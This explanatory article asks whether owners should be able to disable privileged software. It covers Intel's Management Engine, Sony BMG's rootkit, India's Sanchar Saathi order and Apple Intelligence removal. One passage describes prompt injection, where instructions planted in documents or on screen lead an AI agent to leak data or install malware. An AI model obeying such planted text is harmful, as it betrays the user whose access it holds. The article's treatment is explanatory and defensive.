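# Should users always be able to disable deeply privileged AI components?

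## What is a deeply privileged AI component, and what does it mean to disable one?

Computers, phones and web browsers now come with artificial intelligence (AI) built in. Some of these AI features only answer questions or edit pictures. Others are AI agents, systems built on an AI model that can also use tools to take actions such as opening files, clicking and sending messages. An agent needs wide access to the device and its user's accounts, which makes it a privileged component, meaning software that can read or change things ordinary applications cannot. Software can also be privileged because it runs in the deep layers of the system.

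People disagree about whether those who use and own a device should always be able to turn such components off. Supporters argue that software with deep access can do great harm when it fails or when an attacker takes it over, and that an owner who cannot stop it has no remedy. Opponents argue that some components protect the device, or protect other people from its user, and that an attacker who takes over the user's account could turn those protections off too. The dispute began long before AI agents, over antivirus programs and the anti-cheat software in online games.

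Part of the disagreement comes from the word "off". Disabling a component means stopping it from running or acting, and keeping it stopped until the person who stopped it decides otherwise. Many controls labeled "off" do less than that.

### From firmware to applications

A computer runs its software in layers, and code in a lower layer can generally inspect and overrule the code above it. Firmware is the lowest layer. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of the hardware and stays in the hardware's own memory when the power goes off. The main firmware starts the machine and then passes control to the operating system. Network cards and storage drives have their own firmware, and some machines also contain management processors, such as Intel's Management Engine, which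 are small separate computers that work independently of the operating system.

Some firmware keeps working after startup. The Intel and AMD processors in most PCs have a special state, System Management Mode (SMM), in which the processor interrupts the operating system, runs code from the PC's manufacturer, and then resumes the operating system. Microsoft, in an account of its protections against firmware attacks, ranks this code as more privileged than even the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines. Samsung Knox's *Protecting the SMM* adds that SMM is invisible to the operating system by design. On newer machines, the chip limits the code to a list of permitted resources, but the manufacturer writes the list and Windows can only read it. A switch in the operating system's settings therefore can't be relied on to disable anything that runs at this level.

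The kernel is the core of the operating system. It runs above the firmware and controls memory, devices and all other programs. The processor enforces the boundary between kernel mode (also called "ring 0") and user mode ("ring 3"). According to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, each application in user mode gets a private range of memory addresses, so if one crashes, the others keep running. All kernel code shares a single range, so a faulty driver, which is an add-on to the kernel that usually operates a piece of hardware, can corrupt the operating system's data. If a driver crashes, the whole machine crashes too.

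System services are programs that the operating system starts automatically and that need no window. They mostly run in user mode, though often with far more rights than any user has. Many Windows services run under the account described in Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account*. This account has administrators' rights, belongs to no logged-on user, has no password, and presents the computer's own credentials to other machines on the network. Microsoft says most services do not need such extensive rights. Ordinary applications form the top layer and run with the rights of whoever started them.

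Software with deeper privileges is harder to stop, but the difficulty also depends on how it was designed. According to secret club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers*, an essay by a security researcher, an administrator can unload most kernel drivers with a single command if their programmers included an unload routine. Without one, a driver stays loaded until the machine restarts, and may load again when it does.

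### Power without kernel code

An ordinary application can already do much of the harm that kernel code could do to a person's files and accounts. The secret club essay uses this point to defend an anti-cheat driver against the complaint that it could steal saved passwords and banking details, since any ordinary application could steal them too. A program running under the user's account can alter most of the user's files, log keystrokes and read the memory of other normal programs. (Private address ranges prevent accidental access, but Windows lets one program open another's memory on request if both run for the same user.) The essay says almost all spyware stays in user mode for this reason. Its writer was not a complete outsider, having taken part in the bug bounty programme of Riot Games, the company behind the driver. The technical point still holds, though it is hardly reassuring. Kernel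 code mainly adds the power to hide, to catch other software that hides, and to resist removal.

An AI agent gets its power from the top layer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, using the applications and data already on the PC. On a typical machine those include a mail program already signed in and a browser with login tokens, small files that let a website recognise a returning customer without asking for the password again. An agent operating that browser doesn't need the password. The shop or bank receives a click from a session it already trusts, and may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent made it.

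Microsoft narrowed this inheritance by giving its agent a separate account, but the agent still had wide access. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) states that the agent could by default use every application installed for all users, and could obtain read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos, the folders where many people keep nearly all the files they care about.

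Unlike an ordinary application, an agent acts on what it reads as well as on its code. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text or images for the agent to follow. Microsoft warns that content planted in a document or in part of a screen could override the agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. Security engineers have long called this kind of weakness a "confused deputy", meaning that code with few rights tricks code with more rights into doing its work. Microsoft reports the same weakness in System Management Mode, but exploiting it there requires malicious code already running on the machine, whereas anyone who knows the email address can try to attack an agent that reads mail.

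### The parts of a built-in agent

A single icon represents several pieces of software in different places, and a control that stops one of them may not stop the others.

Windows treats the files that hold an AI model as separate components. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes one of them, Phi Silica, a small language model that runs on the PC's own AI chip and serves features across Windows and its applications rather than a single assistant. The technology site Notebookcheck counted nine AI components in a list for Windows 11 and found that three of them, Content Extraction, Image Search and Semantic Analysis, were missing from the page for consumers. Their names suggest that they process the user's own material, although a name is weak evidence of what a component does. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026) reports that new versions of the models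 arrive every few weeks.

A background service loads the model and waits for requests. It can keep running with no window open. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported that agents on Windows could run constantly in the background once someone turned the feature on. The agent's account and permissions determine which files and programs it may access.

The component also includes connections to other software. On Windows, small programs that Microsoft calls agent connectors link the agent to applications and system tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. An assistant may also send harder requests to a larger model in the vendor's data centre, and the vendor may keep a history of them. The last part, and the only one most people ever see, is the buttons and shortcuts, such as the taskbar icon, the menu entry and perhaps a key on the keyboard.

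### Who can hold a switch

The user is the person at the device, and the owner is whoever the device belongs to. The administrator is whoever has the rights to change its system settings, and the vendor is the company that supplies the component and its updates. On a home computer, the user, owner and administrator are often one person. An employer owns a work laptop and has its IT department administer it, while a parent both owns and administers a child's tablet.

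In Microsoft's preview, only an administrator could turn on the agent features, and doing so turned them on for everyone with an account on that PC, including other administrators, so one member of a household could decide for all of them. The vendor's control can affect many more devices than one PC. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to be signed by a trusted source so that malicious or badly behaved ones can be revoked and blocked. A user off switch lets the person using or owning a device disable a component on that device. A developer shutdown happens when the company that runs an AI system stops it for some or all users at once, without the individual user's involvement.

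### Six degrees of "off"

Porter is an invented assistant that comes with a laptop's operating system. A small model on the disk handles simple requests, and a large one in the vendor's data centre handles the rest. Porter's service starts with the machine and keeps an index of the owner's documents. Porter also has its own account, permission to use the Documents folder, a connector to her mail, and a taskbar icon. It is halfway through sorting a year of receipts and mailing them to her accountant when she decides she wants it off.

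She might begin by hiding the button, but this removes only the icon. Receipts keep going out and the service keeps indexing, and she has lost the most convenient way to notice either.

Stopping the current task ends the mailing but doesn't recall messages already sent. The service and the index remain active, and the next request or job on Porter's schedule starts it working again. Even this limited form of "off" can take extra steps. In Microsoft's preview, the PC would not go to sleep while the agent had active conversations, and a person shutting it down could see a warning that someone else was still using the machine. To avoid this, users could close the conversations or quit the application from its system tray icon.

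If she revokes access, Porter still runs and answers, but it can no longer open her documents or her mail. Whatever it copied, indexed or uploaded earlier stays where it is until somebody deletes it. Porter may also still have other ways to reach her files. In Microsoft's preview, an agent set to "Never allow" for the six personal folders could still read any folder open to all signed-in users, such as the public ones. And if the mail company's server keeps its own record of Porter's permission, she has to cancel it there too.

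To disable Porter, she needs administrator rights. Once disabled, the service stops and no longer starts with the machine, from a shortcut, or on a schedule. The model files remain on the disk, and other features that use the same model can still run it. She can tell whether Porter is really disabled only after a restart and the next few updates, because an update can replace components and reset preferences. If the vendor's next update turns Porter back on, she has only paused it. Some users evidently expect this to happen. The download site MajorGeeks lists a tool for removing AI from Windows that installs a custom update package solely to keep the AI packages from coming back. The listing is evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show how often Windows actually reinstalls anything.

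Removing Porter deletes its code and data from the laptop, including any model files. Vendors do not always offer this. Notebookcheck reports that a preview update of 28 July 2026 let people remove the image-generation component from supported Windows PCs. After removal, no part of Porter runs on the device, but the vendor's servers may still hold her history. Removal is not always more lasting than turning Porter off in settings, because an update can reinstall a deleted component, whereas the setting lasts if updates preserve it. She can also reverse the setting without a large download.

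The last degree is verifying that Porter is off. The settings page shows "Off", but the vendor's own software produces that page. She can check the list of running programs or use a second device to monitor the laptop's network traffic. The list of programs comes from the operating system, so it omits any program the operating system cannot detect.

### Checking what a machine has loaded

Three mechanisms already exist for establishing what software a computer has started, and they recur in most arguments about components that must stay on.

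Secure Boot is a firmware check that decides which software may run while the machine starts. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes two lists, one of trusted signatures and file fingerprints and one of forbidden ones. Software runs only if it matches the trusted list and not the forbidden one. Most owners accept the lists that Microsoft and the PC's manufacturer supply, but they can replace them with their own. The status that Secure Boot displays can be wrong. Machines infected with the BlackLotus malware reported it as active and enforcing when it had stopped protecting the later stages of startup.

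The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores cryptographic keys and a record of how the machine started. Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* calls it passive because it only receives commands and returns responses; it blocks nothing by itself. During startup, each piece of software computes a fingerprint of the next piece and sends it to the chip before running that piece, so no piece can erase the record of its own loading until the machine restarts. With Windows' disk encryption, the chip lets the system use the encryption key only if the fingerprints match the expected ones.

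In remote attestation, the chip signs a report of the fingerprints it has recorded, and the device sends the report to a distant server, which checks what software the device has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose system refuses to deal with a device unless it can confirm that the device is in a good state. Employers use the same method. A company's management server can grant or deny a device access to a protected resource based on such a report, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview*.

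At present, this is little help to an owner who wants to know about Porter. Windows stops taking fingerprints once the system has reached its starting state, partly to protect privacy, and the record Microsoft describes doesn't show which applications are in use. It could confirm which kernel and early drivers loaded, but it would miss an assistant that started a minute later. Birkholz and colleagues note that the chain could go further, with the kernel fingerprinting an application. But the reports are mostly useful to someone other than the person holding the device. In another example from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer releases the key to an AI model only to devices that pass attestation, to keep the model's details from attackers, who may include the customer who bought the device.

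## What happened when earlier privileged software could not be switched off?

For two decades, device owners have struggled with privileged software that they couldn't turn off. Intel put such software in its chipsets, Sony BMG put it on music CDs, and India's government ordered phone makers to install it. Each time, people had trouble finding out whether an off switch existed.

### Intel's Management Engine

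The Management Engine is a separate computer inside Intel's chipsets. In May 2017, the digital-rights group EFF reported that the engine dated from 2008 and had direct access to a machine's memory, screen, keyboard and network. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, by researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, attributes this access to the engine's location in the chip that carries almost all traffic between the main processor and external devices. By version 11, the engine ran its own complete operating system. Intel keeps the code secret, and the engine runs only modules that Intel has signed, so owners can't read or replace them.

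One optional module, Active Management Technology (AMT), lets a company's IT staff control its PCs remotely. On 1 May 2017 Intel disclosed that attackers could bypass AMT's password check and then control a PC's screen and keyboard or start it from a different operating system. Intel (2017) rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and listed affected firmware for the first seven generations of its Core processors. Consumer PCs with consumer firmware did not have the flaw. The remote attack worked only if someone had already set up AMT, which was often not done by default, but on some Windows machines any local user could set it up. Attackers eventually used the flaw, and the US government added it to a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in January 2022, according to NIST's entry for it.

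Owners could turn AMT off or install Intel's fix, but they could not turn off the Management Engine it ran on, where other modules handled tasks such as tracking and wiping stolen laptops. EFF argued that a flaw in one of those modules could be as bad as the one in AMT, or worse. It asked Intel for a supported way to disable the engine or, if that was impossible, a minimal version that outsiders could audit.

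Disabling the engine completely was technically difficult because it initialises the hardware, manages power and starts the main processor. According to the documentation of Dasharo, an open-source replacement for PC firmware, owners could delete the engine's firmware completely on early models, but a newer PC will not boot without it. Owners of newer PCs could at most hope to stop whatever the engine did after startup.

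A free tool called me_cleaner disables Intel's Management Engine by deleting parts of its firmware. Trammell Hudson discovered the method and Nicola Corna turned it into a program. Intel had signed each section of the firmware separately, but it protected the table that lists the sections with only a checksum, a number that anyone can recalculate. The tool can therefore remove sections and correct the table, and the remaining sections still pass the signature check. On version 11 it keeps the four modules that startup requires. The engine initialises the hardware, then stops with an error because the rest of its software is missing. Developing the method took some trial and error, because after certain failures the engine entered a recovery mode and the PC shut down about half an hour later.

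In 2017, researchers at Positive Technologies found that Intel had built a tidier way to disable the engine. Intel supplies motherboard manufacturers with programs for configuring the engine, and copies circulate on the internet. In the programs' files, the researchers noticed a field named "reserve_hap" with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". A web search connected the name to a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency. When the researchers switched on the setting, a single bit in the flash chip that stores the firmware, a status tool reported "Alt Disable Mode" and the engine stopped responding to the operating system.

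An engine that doesn't respond could still be running, so the researchers examined its startup code. Normally a module called BUP, for "bring-up", initialises the hardware and then launches the engine's other processes. With the HAP bit set, BUP still initialises the hardware but then enters a loop that ends only when the machine restarts or shuts down. The researchers found no code that could take the engine out of this mode. They also deleted modules that the engine would need later, and it did not crash, which suggests that it never got that far. The modules that run before the loop remain active, so a flaw in one of them would still expose the machine.

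Intel confirmed the connection to the government programme, telling the researchers that it had made the change for equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the programme. It said the change had undergone "a limited validation cycle" and was "not an officially supported configuration". Limited testing is a fair reason not to recommend a setting to millions of people, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the documentation, where expert owners could have weighed the risk themselves.

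### What can break when the engine is off

Disabling the engine stops some protective functions. Protectli, a maker of small network computers, warns that the HAP method also disables Intel's built-in version of the TPM security chip. An owner who relies on it needs a separate chip. Deleting modules causes worse failures. The *ME Cleaner* page from coreboot, another open-source firmware project, lists a malfunctioning TPM and random shutdowns among the problems seen afterwards. Dasharo warns that even when the engine is disabled cleanly, the sleep mode that Windows uses on recent laptops does not work properly.

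A more serious objection is that disabling the engine might weaken verified boot. Intel's Boot Guard makes the hardware check the firmware's signature before running it, so that malware can't install itself beneath the operating system. Positive Technologies found that the engine still initialises Boot Guard in HAP mode, but also sets an extra bit in Boot Guard's policies. The researchers couldn't determine what this bit controlled, so owners who used the hidden switch had no way to find out whether they were weakening that protection.

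On newer machines, verified boot can remove the off switch. *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025), by Dasharo's developer 3mdeb, describes firmware for two laptop models that reached the third level of an open security rating. The second level already requires the manufacturer to "fuse" Boot Guard, which means writing its settings and signing keys permanently into the hardware. Fusing counts as a security improvement under the rating, but it also permanently locks the part of the flash chip that contains the HAP bit, the stronger off switch, so the owner can no longer set it from software on the laptop.

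The firmware can still use a softer method, which is to send the engine a command to disable itself. The engine then stays disabled until the firmware sends the opposite command. With this method, the engine runs longer before halting than it does with the HAP bit, and its complete firmware has to stay on the chip. Updating that firmware is also awkward. 3mdeb's usual procedure holds the update in memory across a restart and needs the engine disabled while its firmware is replaced, but disabling the engine requires a restart that erases the update from memory. The company left this problem for a later release, although the parts of a disabled engine that still run at startup can need security fixes like any other firmware.

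3mdeb sees locks as a problem mainly when a third party imposes them. It argues that an owner who holds the keys can benefit from them, so verified boot need not mean giving up control of the machine. This answers much of the objection, though fusing is irreversible no matter who does it.

An owner's options now depend heavily on who made the computer. Dasharo's firmware menu offers both methods, and its developers test them on boards with Alder Lake (twelfth-generation Intel Core) and later processors. The older me_cleaner supports the engine only up to version 11.

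Confirming that the Intel Management Engine is disabled is harder than choosing the setting to disable it. *The Intel Management Engine*, a support article by the laptop maker Star Labs, explains that the common checking tools look for the engine through its connection to the operating system. If the firmware has only hidden that connection, the tools report no engine. Star Labs trusts only the firmware's startup log, where mode 0 means the engine is running normally and mode 3 means it is disabled. A free program can read this log on machines with coreboot, but reading it on the conventional firmware that Star Labs also ships takes specialised hardware.

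### Sony BMG's hidden copy protection

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, was selling CDs that installed copy-protection software on Windows PCs. It had bought two such products from small companies, XCP from First4Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (Halderman and Felten) reports that XCP was on more than 4.7 million discs and MediaMax on over 20 million. At the time, Windows automatically ran a program from a disc when someone inserted it. XCP showed a licence agreement before installing its protection, but *Cleaning Up Sony's Rootkit Mess* (Edelman, 2005) notes that Sony did not disclose its practices in the agreement or the installer. MediaMax installed its driver before showing its agreement, and left the driver on the PC even if the person declined.

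XCP also installed a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence. When a Windows program requests a list of files, running programs or settings from the kernel, the kernel finds the right function in a table of addresses. XCP's driver changed entries in that table so that these requests went through its own code first. That code removed every item whose name began with `$sys$` before returning the list. XCP's own programs had names with that prefix, so an administrator's tools did not show them, but the driver gave XCP's programs the full list.

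The driver did not check who had made the files it was hiding, so any program could hide by adopting the prefix, and at least two Trojan horses did. This most helped malware without administrator rights, which normally can't install a rootkit but on these PCs could use Sony's to hide from the administrator.

Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, found the rootkit on his own computer while testing a detection tool, and published his discovery on 31 October 2005. Removing XCP by hand was risky because it had inserted itself among the drivers that operate the CD drive. Anyone who deleted its files without also editing the settings that referred to them could disable the drive or leave the PC unable to start.

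To get the uninstaller, a customer had to fill in an online form with personal information, wait days for an email, fill in a second form and install a program, wait for another email, and click a link. The uninstaller worked only on that PC and only for a limited time. Halderman and Felten found the procedure hard to explain except as a way to deter people from uninstalling.

CodeSupport, a program that came with the form for requesting Sony's uninstaller, did more damage than the difficulty of getting the uninstaller. Halderman and Felten, in *Sony's Web-Based Uninstaller Opens a Big Security Hole; Sony to Recall Discs*, judged it a far greater risk than the original rootkit. It stayed on the PC after the customer left Sony's site, and because it never checked where code came from, any web page could make it download and run code. Someone who had requested the uninstaller but never received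 it could lose control of the computer by visiting a malicious page. MediaMax's uninstaller had the same flaw. An ordinary downloadable program would have avoided the problem, but Halderman and Felten suspected that the vendors had rejected one because they wanted to be able to change or cancel the uninstaller later.

Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs that November. A federal judge gave final approval to a class-action settlement in May 2006. According to EFF's *Customers Will Get Compensation for Flawed Copy-Protection* (2006), the main terms let buyers get the same music without copy protection and required the company to stop making discs with either product. Kaplan's *Sony BMG settles with FTC* reports a further $4.25 million settlement with 39 states.

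The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its own charges and settled them in January 2007, without an admission by the company. "Consumers' computers belong to them," FTC chairman Deborah Platt Majoras said in the agency's *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks, Limited CD Use*. The commission charged the lack of a reasonable way to find and remove the software as an unfair practice, separate from the installation without consent. The settlement, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007), barred Sony BMG from hiding such software and required it to provide a working uninstaller and pay up to $150 towards repairs for people whose computers were damaged by their attempts to remove XCP.

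The order still allowed Sony BMG to make a disc unplayable on a PC without the copy-protection software, as long as the packaging disclosed this. The company could also leave behind a small file that counted copies, if it told the customer beforehand and the file did no harm. Owners gained the right to remove the software, but not the right to keep using the disc in their computers without it.

### India's Sanchar Saathi order

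On 28 November 2025, India's Department of Telecommunications directed manufacturers and importers to pre-install its Sanchar Saathi app on all new handsets for use in the country. It gave them 90 days and told them to try to add the app by software update to phones already on their way to customers (Ministry of Communications, *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App*, 2025). People can use the app to report suspected fraud or a lost phone, and to check a handset's IMEI, the number that identifies it to mobile networks. The ministry wanted to curb the resale of stolen phones and the use of copied IMEIs.

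The most contentious clause required manufacturers to ensure that the app's "functionalities are not disabled or restricted". The ministry's announcement did not expressly forbid owners to delete the app, but a manufacturer could reasonably doubt whether a phone with an ordinary delete button would comply. Reuters, in a report carried by Outlook Business as *Govt Orders Smartphone Makers to Preload Sanchar Saathi Cybersecurity App*, described the app as non-removable. The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, then said publicly that it was "completely optional" and that anyone could delete it. Telco Magazine's *India's Sanchar Saathi Mandate Reshapes Device Policy* pointed out that this contradicted the written order, which manufacturers had to follow until it was formally amended.

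Opposition politicians and digital-rights activists objected to the app being mandatory and to the risk of surveillance, and Apple also criticized the order. The Hindu added that pre-installed apps typically receive higher privileges than those people download. Critics were mostly worried about what the app might later become, since the ministry had not asked for special permissions in its announcement. Even so, an order covering every handset prevents buyers from avoiding software they dislike by choosing another brand.

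The ministry sensibly argued for pre-installing the app because the people most exposed to fraud may be the least likely to look for an app against it. That argument does not justify preventing removal. When someone reports a phone stolen, the mobile networks block it by refusing its IMEI, so a thief gains nothing by deleting the app. An owner who deletes it puts nobody else at risk. The makers of game anti-cheat drivers, by contrast, can at least argue that a player who turns the driver off affects other players.

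The government withdrew the mandate on 3 December, five days after issuing it. India's Ministry of Communications, in *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025), presented this as a success, saying that 14 million people had downloaded the app, 600,000 had registered to download it in a single day, and compulsion was no longer necessary. Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025) attributed the decision to the objections. The timing favours Bloomberg's explanation, and the controversy may well have prompted some of those registrations. The retreat was also incomplete, as Waghre argued in *India Oversteps and (Partially) Backtracks on Plans to Intrude into Mobile Devices* (2025), because the department had issued separate directions on the same day as the mandate that tied messaging accounts to a phone's SIM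 card.

### Secrecy and selective exits

Secrecy harmed customers differently in the two corporate cases. Sony BMG's customers didn't know there was anything to remove. Intel's customers could learn that the engine existed, but not enough about it to judge whether disabling it was safe. India's order became public within days, so critics could attack its wording before the deadline for putting the app on phones, without having to reverse-engineer anything. Publicity was not the only difference from the corporate cases, since a minister also has to answer to voters.

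The companies that controlled removal also had reasons to make it difficult. Halderman and Felten traced the obstructive uninstallers to the suppliers' business model. Each PC with XCP or MediaMax installed made the product more attractive to other record labels, so the suppliers had a reason to discourage removal. They were also start-ups with little reputation to lose, which made them more willing than Sony BMG to take risks with customers' security. Intel's incentives were different, but its signature requirement had a similar effect, since owners could not install an audited replacement for the engine unless Intel signed it.

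Only Intel is known to have built an off switch for a favoured customer. That switch, the HAP bit, is good evidence that most of the engine was unnecessary once a PC had started. It is weaker evidence that everyone could safely have used it, because a government agency can test its machines and give up features that a household may want. The later practice of small manufacturers is more relevant to ordinary owners. Star Labs sells laptops to the public with the engine already disabled. It uses the switch because it found it reliable, whereas deleting the engine's modules made machines unstable. Nitrokey's *Disabling Intel Management Engine* lists other computers that ship with the engine disabled.

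## Which built-in AI components can users switch off today?

In 2026 Apple removed the general off switch for Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its products, while Microsoft added ways to remove its Copilot assistant from Windows. Google's Chrome browser lets people turn off the AI model it stores on their computers, but if they only delete its files, the files may reappear.

### Apple's general switch disappears

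Until September 2026 a single setting controlled Apple Intelligence. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*, users could open "Apple Intelligence & Siri" in the settings and turn Apple Intelligence off. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, had its own switch and kept working. According to Burke's *Can you delete Apple Intelligence data on Mac to free up storage?*, Apple's support pages for macOS 15 and 26 said that turning the feature off also removed the AI models, its largest part, from the Mac.

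Apple had already weakened that choice once. At first, Apple Intelligence stayed off until the owner turned it on, but MacRumors' *Save 7GB of iPhone Storage Just by Toggling This Switch* reported that iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3 turned it on automatically. After that, owners who didn't want it had to notice that it was on and opt out.

macOS 27 and iOS 27 have no general switch. Apple says Apple Intelligence is now automatically available "as part of the operating system" on eligible devices. A Mac downloads the models the next time it goes online after the upgrade, and MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026) says the owner can't prevent it. Earlier opt-outs did not carry over either. By users' accounts, upgrading to iOS 27 turned the features back on for people who had disabled Apple Intelligence before.

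Siri AI, the new conversational version of Siri, is a partial exception. MacRumors' *Siri AI*, a running list of news about the assistant, reports that Siri AI downloads once a user opts in. People who decline still have the shared models on their disks, along with any other features they haven't turned off.

Apple has not said why it withdrew the switch. It came closest in its June announcement of the new system, where Apple (2026) quoted its software chief, Craig Federighi, on the company's effort to "integrate powerful AI into the core of our platforms". That describes the design but doesn't explain why an owner can't decline it. There may be an engineering reason, since Mail, Safari, the Finder and many other programs now use Apple Intelligence, and each would need a way to work without it.

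Apple's operating system can already run with Apple Intelligence inactive. Apple says the features do not currently work on supported devices bought in mainland China, and may become unavailable on any device while the Siri language and the device language differ. We can't tell from this whether the model files are present on those devices.

Apple does not seem to have restored the switch since. MacRumors had listed no such change by 30 November, when Apple was testing version 27.3. On 20 November, Tsai (2026) was still updating *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* with links to unofficial guides for turning the features off.

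### What the remaining settings block

Owners can still turn off many features one at a time. Apple lists Mac settings for Siri AI, summaries of messages, emails and notifications, personalised replies in Mail, voicemail suggestions, the cards that show context during a call, and writing prompts in the Journal app. Someone who wants a voice assistant without the new AI can choose "Siri Classic". The settings are spread across several apps, so finding them all takes some time.

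Screen Time, a tool intended mainly for parents, controls some of the remaining components. Apple's *Change Intelligence & Siri settings in Screen Time on Mac* says it can restrict image creation, Writing Tools (which rewrite and proofread text), "Intelligence Extensions", Siri and automatic answers to sums. Adults can apply the restrictions to themselves, but on an iPhone they first have to turn on Content & Privacy Restrictions, which few people would think of as an AI setting.

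Even together, these controls may not turn off everything the old switch did. Apple lists about 40 Apple Intelligence features across its devices, but its page on turning features off lists far fewer. Many features run only when a user asks for them, such as the tool that makes a film from a photo library. Others make suggestions unprompted, including one that proposes names for files and folders in the Finder and has no separate entry on that page. An owner who has turned off every listed feature still can't be sure that the models are idle.

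Some controls only hide a button. Tsai links to a tip from Dan Moren of the site Six Colors for removing the AI writing controls from Mail's message window. Moren had to close and reopen a draft before the ordinary formatting bar returned.

Companies and schools have finer controls than households. Apple's *IntelligenceSettings* describes restrictions that administrators can send to "supervised" devices, which an organisation manages closely. Administrators can separately block Writing Tools, custom emoji, email summaries, web page summaries in Safari and several other features. Apple's example contains no single key that blocks everything.

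Administrators also cannot allow only the AI that runs on the device. During the testing of version 27, someone asked for this in a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Apple Intelligence Management*, on behalf of organisations that object to sending data to outside servers. An Apple product manager replied that no such option existed and that administrators could turn off the individual features that might use a server. He or she also promised more controls for Siri AI in later test versions. Apple does have on-device-only settings for dictation and translation.

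### Why estimates of the storage differ

The loss most owners can see is disk space. Apple says the models need up to 14 GB on newer, better-equipped Macs and up to 8 GB on other supported ones. Macs themselves often report more. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence is eating up to 30GB on some Macs* (2026) collected these readings from the Storage page in the Mac's settings:

| Mac | Space shown for Apple Intelligence | Apple's stated maximum |
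|---|---|---|
| M1 MacBook Air and MacBook Neo | about 14 GB | 8 GB |
| M4 Pro Mac mini | 20.67 GB | 14 GB |
| M3 MacBook Air, fresh install of a test version | 22.42 GB | 14 GB |
| M3 Pro MacBook Pro, reported on Reddit | 24.35 GB | 14 GB |
| Unspecified Mac, near-final test version, reported on Reddit | 30.16 GB | Depends on the model |

More powerful Macs receive a larger model, which explains some of the difference. Apple also says that usage can temporarily exceed its figures during and shortly after an update, while new models download and old ones are still on the disk. That could explain a high reading on a Mac that has just upgraded, but it fits the fresh installation less well, since that Mac should have had no older models to replace.

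A deletion test by the site AppleInsider suggests that the Storage page overstates how much space Apple Intelligence uses. The page showed 27.59 GB for Apple Intelligence before the test and 3.07 GB afterwards, a drop of about 24.5 GB, but free space on the disk grew by only about 14 GB, roughly 10 GB less. The page may count some data twice, or include space that macOS had already treated as available. MacDailyNews notes that Apple hasn't said whether its official limits are supposed to match the page.

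Even 14 GB matters on a small disk. The basic complaint predates macOS 27, since Burke's Mac showed 14.6 GB for Apple Intelligence under macOS 26. But Burke could turn the feature off and, according to Apple, get the space back. MacRumors' *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026) reports that under macOS 27, disabling individual features leaves the models on the drive.

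### How RemoveMacAI works

The first workarounds were crude. In its test, AppleInsider started the Mac in recovery mode and deleted the main folder of models by hand. The Mac started normally afterwards, but the models could start reinstalling automatically. The German site MacTechNews, in *Apple Intelligence frisst Speicherplatz* ("Apple Intelligence devours storage"), advised most people against the instructions then in circulation. Those instructions required deep changes such as turning off System Integrity Protection, which stops even an administrator from altering macOS's own files, and the site doubted that the changes would survive system updates.

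RemoveMacAI, a free command-line tool that drew wide attention in early October 2026, avoids the worst of these problems. In a text that Tsai quotes, its developer, Om Lahore, says the first of the tool's three steps is to install a configuration profile, a file of settings of the kind employers use to manage their Macs. The profile applies Apple's own restrictions on Apple Intelligence and forces the settings for which Apple provides no restriction.

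The tool then uses macOS's asset service, which downloads and stores the models, to remove them. Since macOS does the deleting, System Integrity Protection stays on. Slashdot's *Mac Users Reclaim 12GB+ of Storage With Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026) quotes a slightly different account from MacRumors, in which the profile switches the asset service off. The developer's version is more plausible because the tool needs the service to remove the models.

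Finally, the profile stops macOS from downloading the removed models again. It redirects each download to a closed port on the Mac itself, so the download fails. Lahore says the owner can reverse all the changes. The tool typically frees about 12 GB.

Mendes (2026), writing for 9to5Mac in *This tool frees up Apple Intelligence storage on macOS*, told readers to think twice about using the tool, and Lovejoy (2026), in the same site's *Apple may have to officially support Apple Intelligence removal on Macs*, repeated that it could be risky. The tool's design suggests some specific risks. A configuration profile can change many settings at once, so the owner has to trust whoever wrote it. Experts can check the code because it is public, but most people who run the tool won't read it.

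Updates could also break the tool. It blocks the models it knows about, so if Apple renames a model or changes how macOS downloads it, deliberately or not, the tool might stop working or interfere with a download that the owner wants. Removing the models also takes away features that some members of a household may need. Apple's list includes detailed image descriptions for blind people who use its screen reader, and these presumably depend on the models too.

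Even so, RemoveMacAI relies on Apple's restrictions and removal service, which suggests that most of the parts of an official switch already exist in macOS 27. Apple would still have to test the switch on every supported device, a much larger job than publishing a tool that people use at their own risk.

### Gruber's two points

John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, has made a point on each side of the dispute. In June he compared asking for a systemwide Apple Intelligence switch to asking for a switch for Spotlight, the search system built into Apple's devices. He seems to think that Apple Intelligence is becoming a general service that the rest of the system uses, and that people don't normally expect to turn off such a service.

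Tsai, a Mac software developer, replied that people can turn off Spotlight, both the search window and nearly all of the indexing behind it, and that this is a good thing. The reply is strong because Spotlight has been part of macOS for two decades and is deeply integrated, yet Apple still lets owners disable it. Comparing Apple Intelligence to Spotlight also leaves out the fact that some Apple Intelligence features send requests to Apple's servers, whereas an index of local files can stay on the device.

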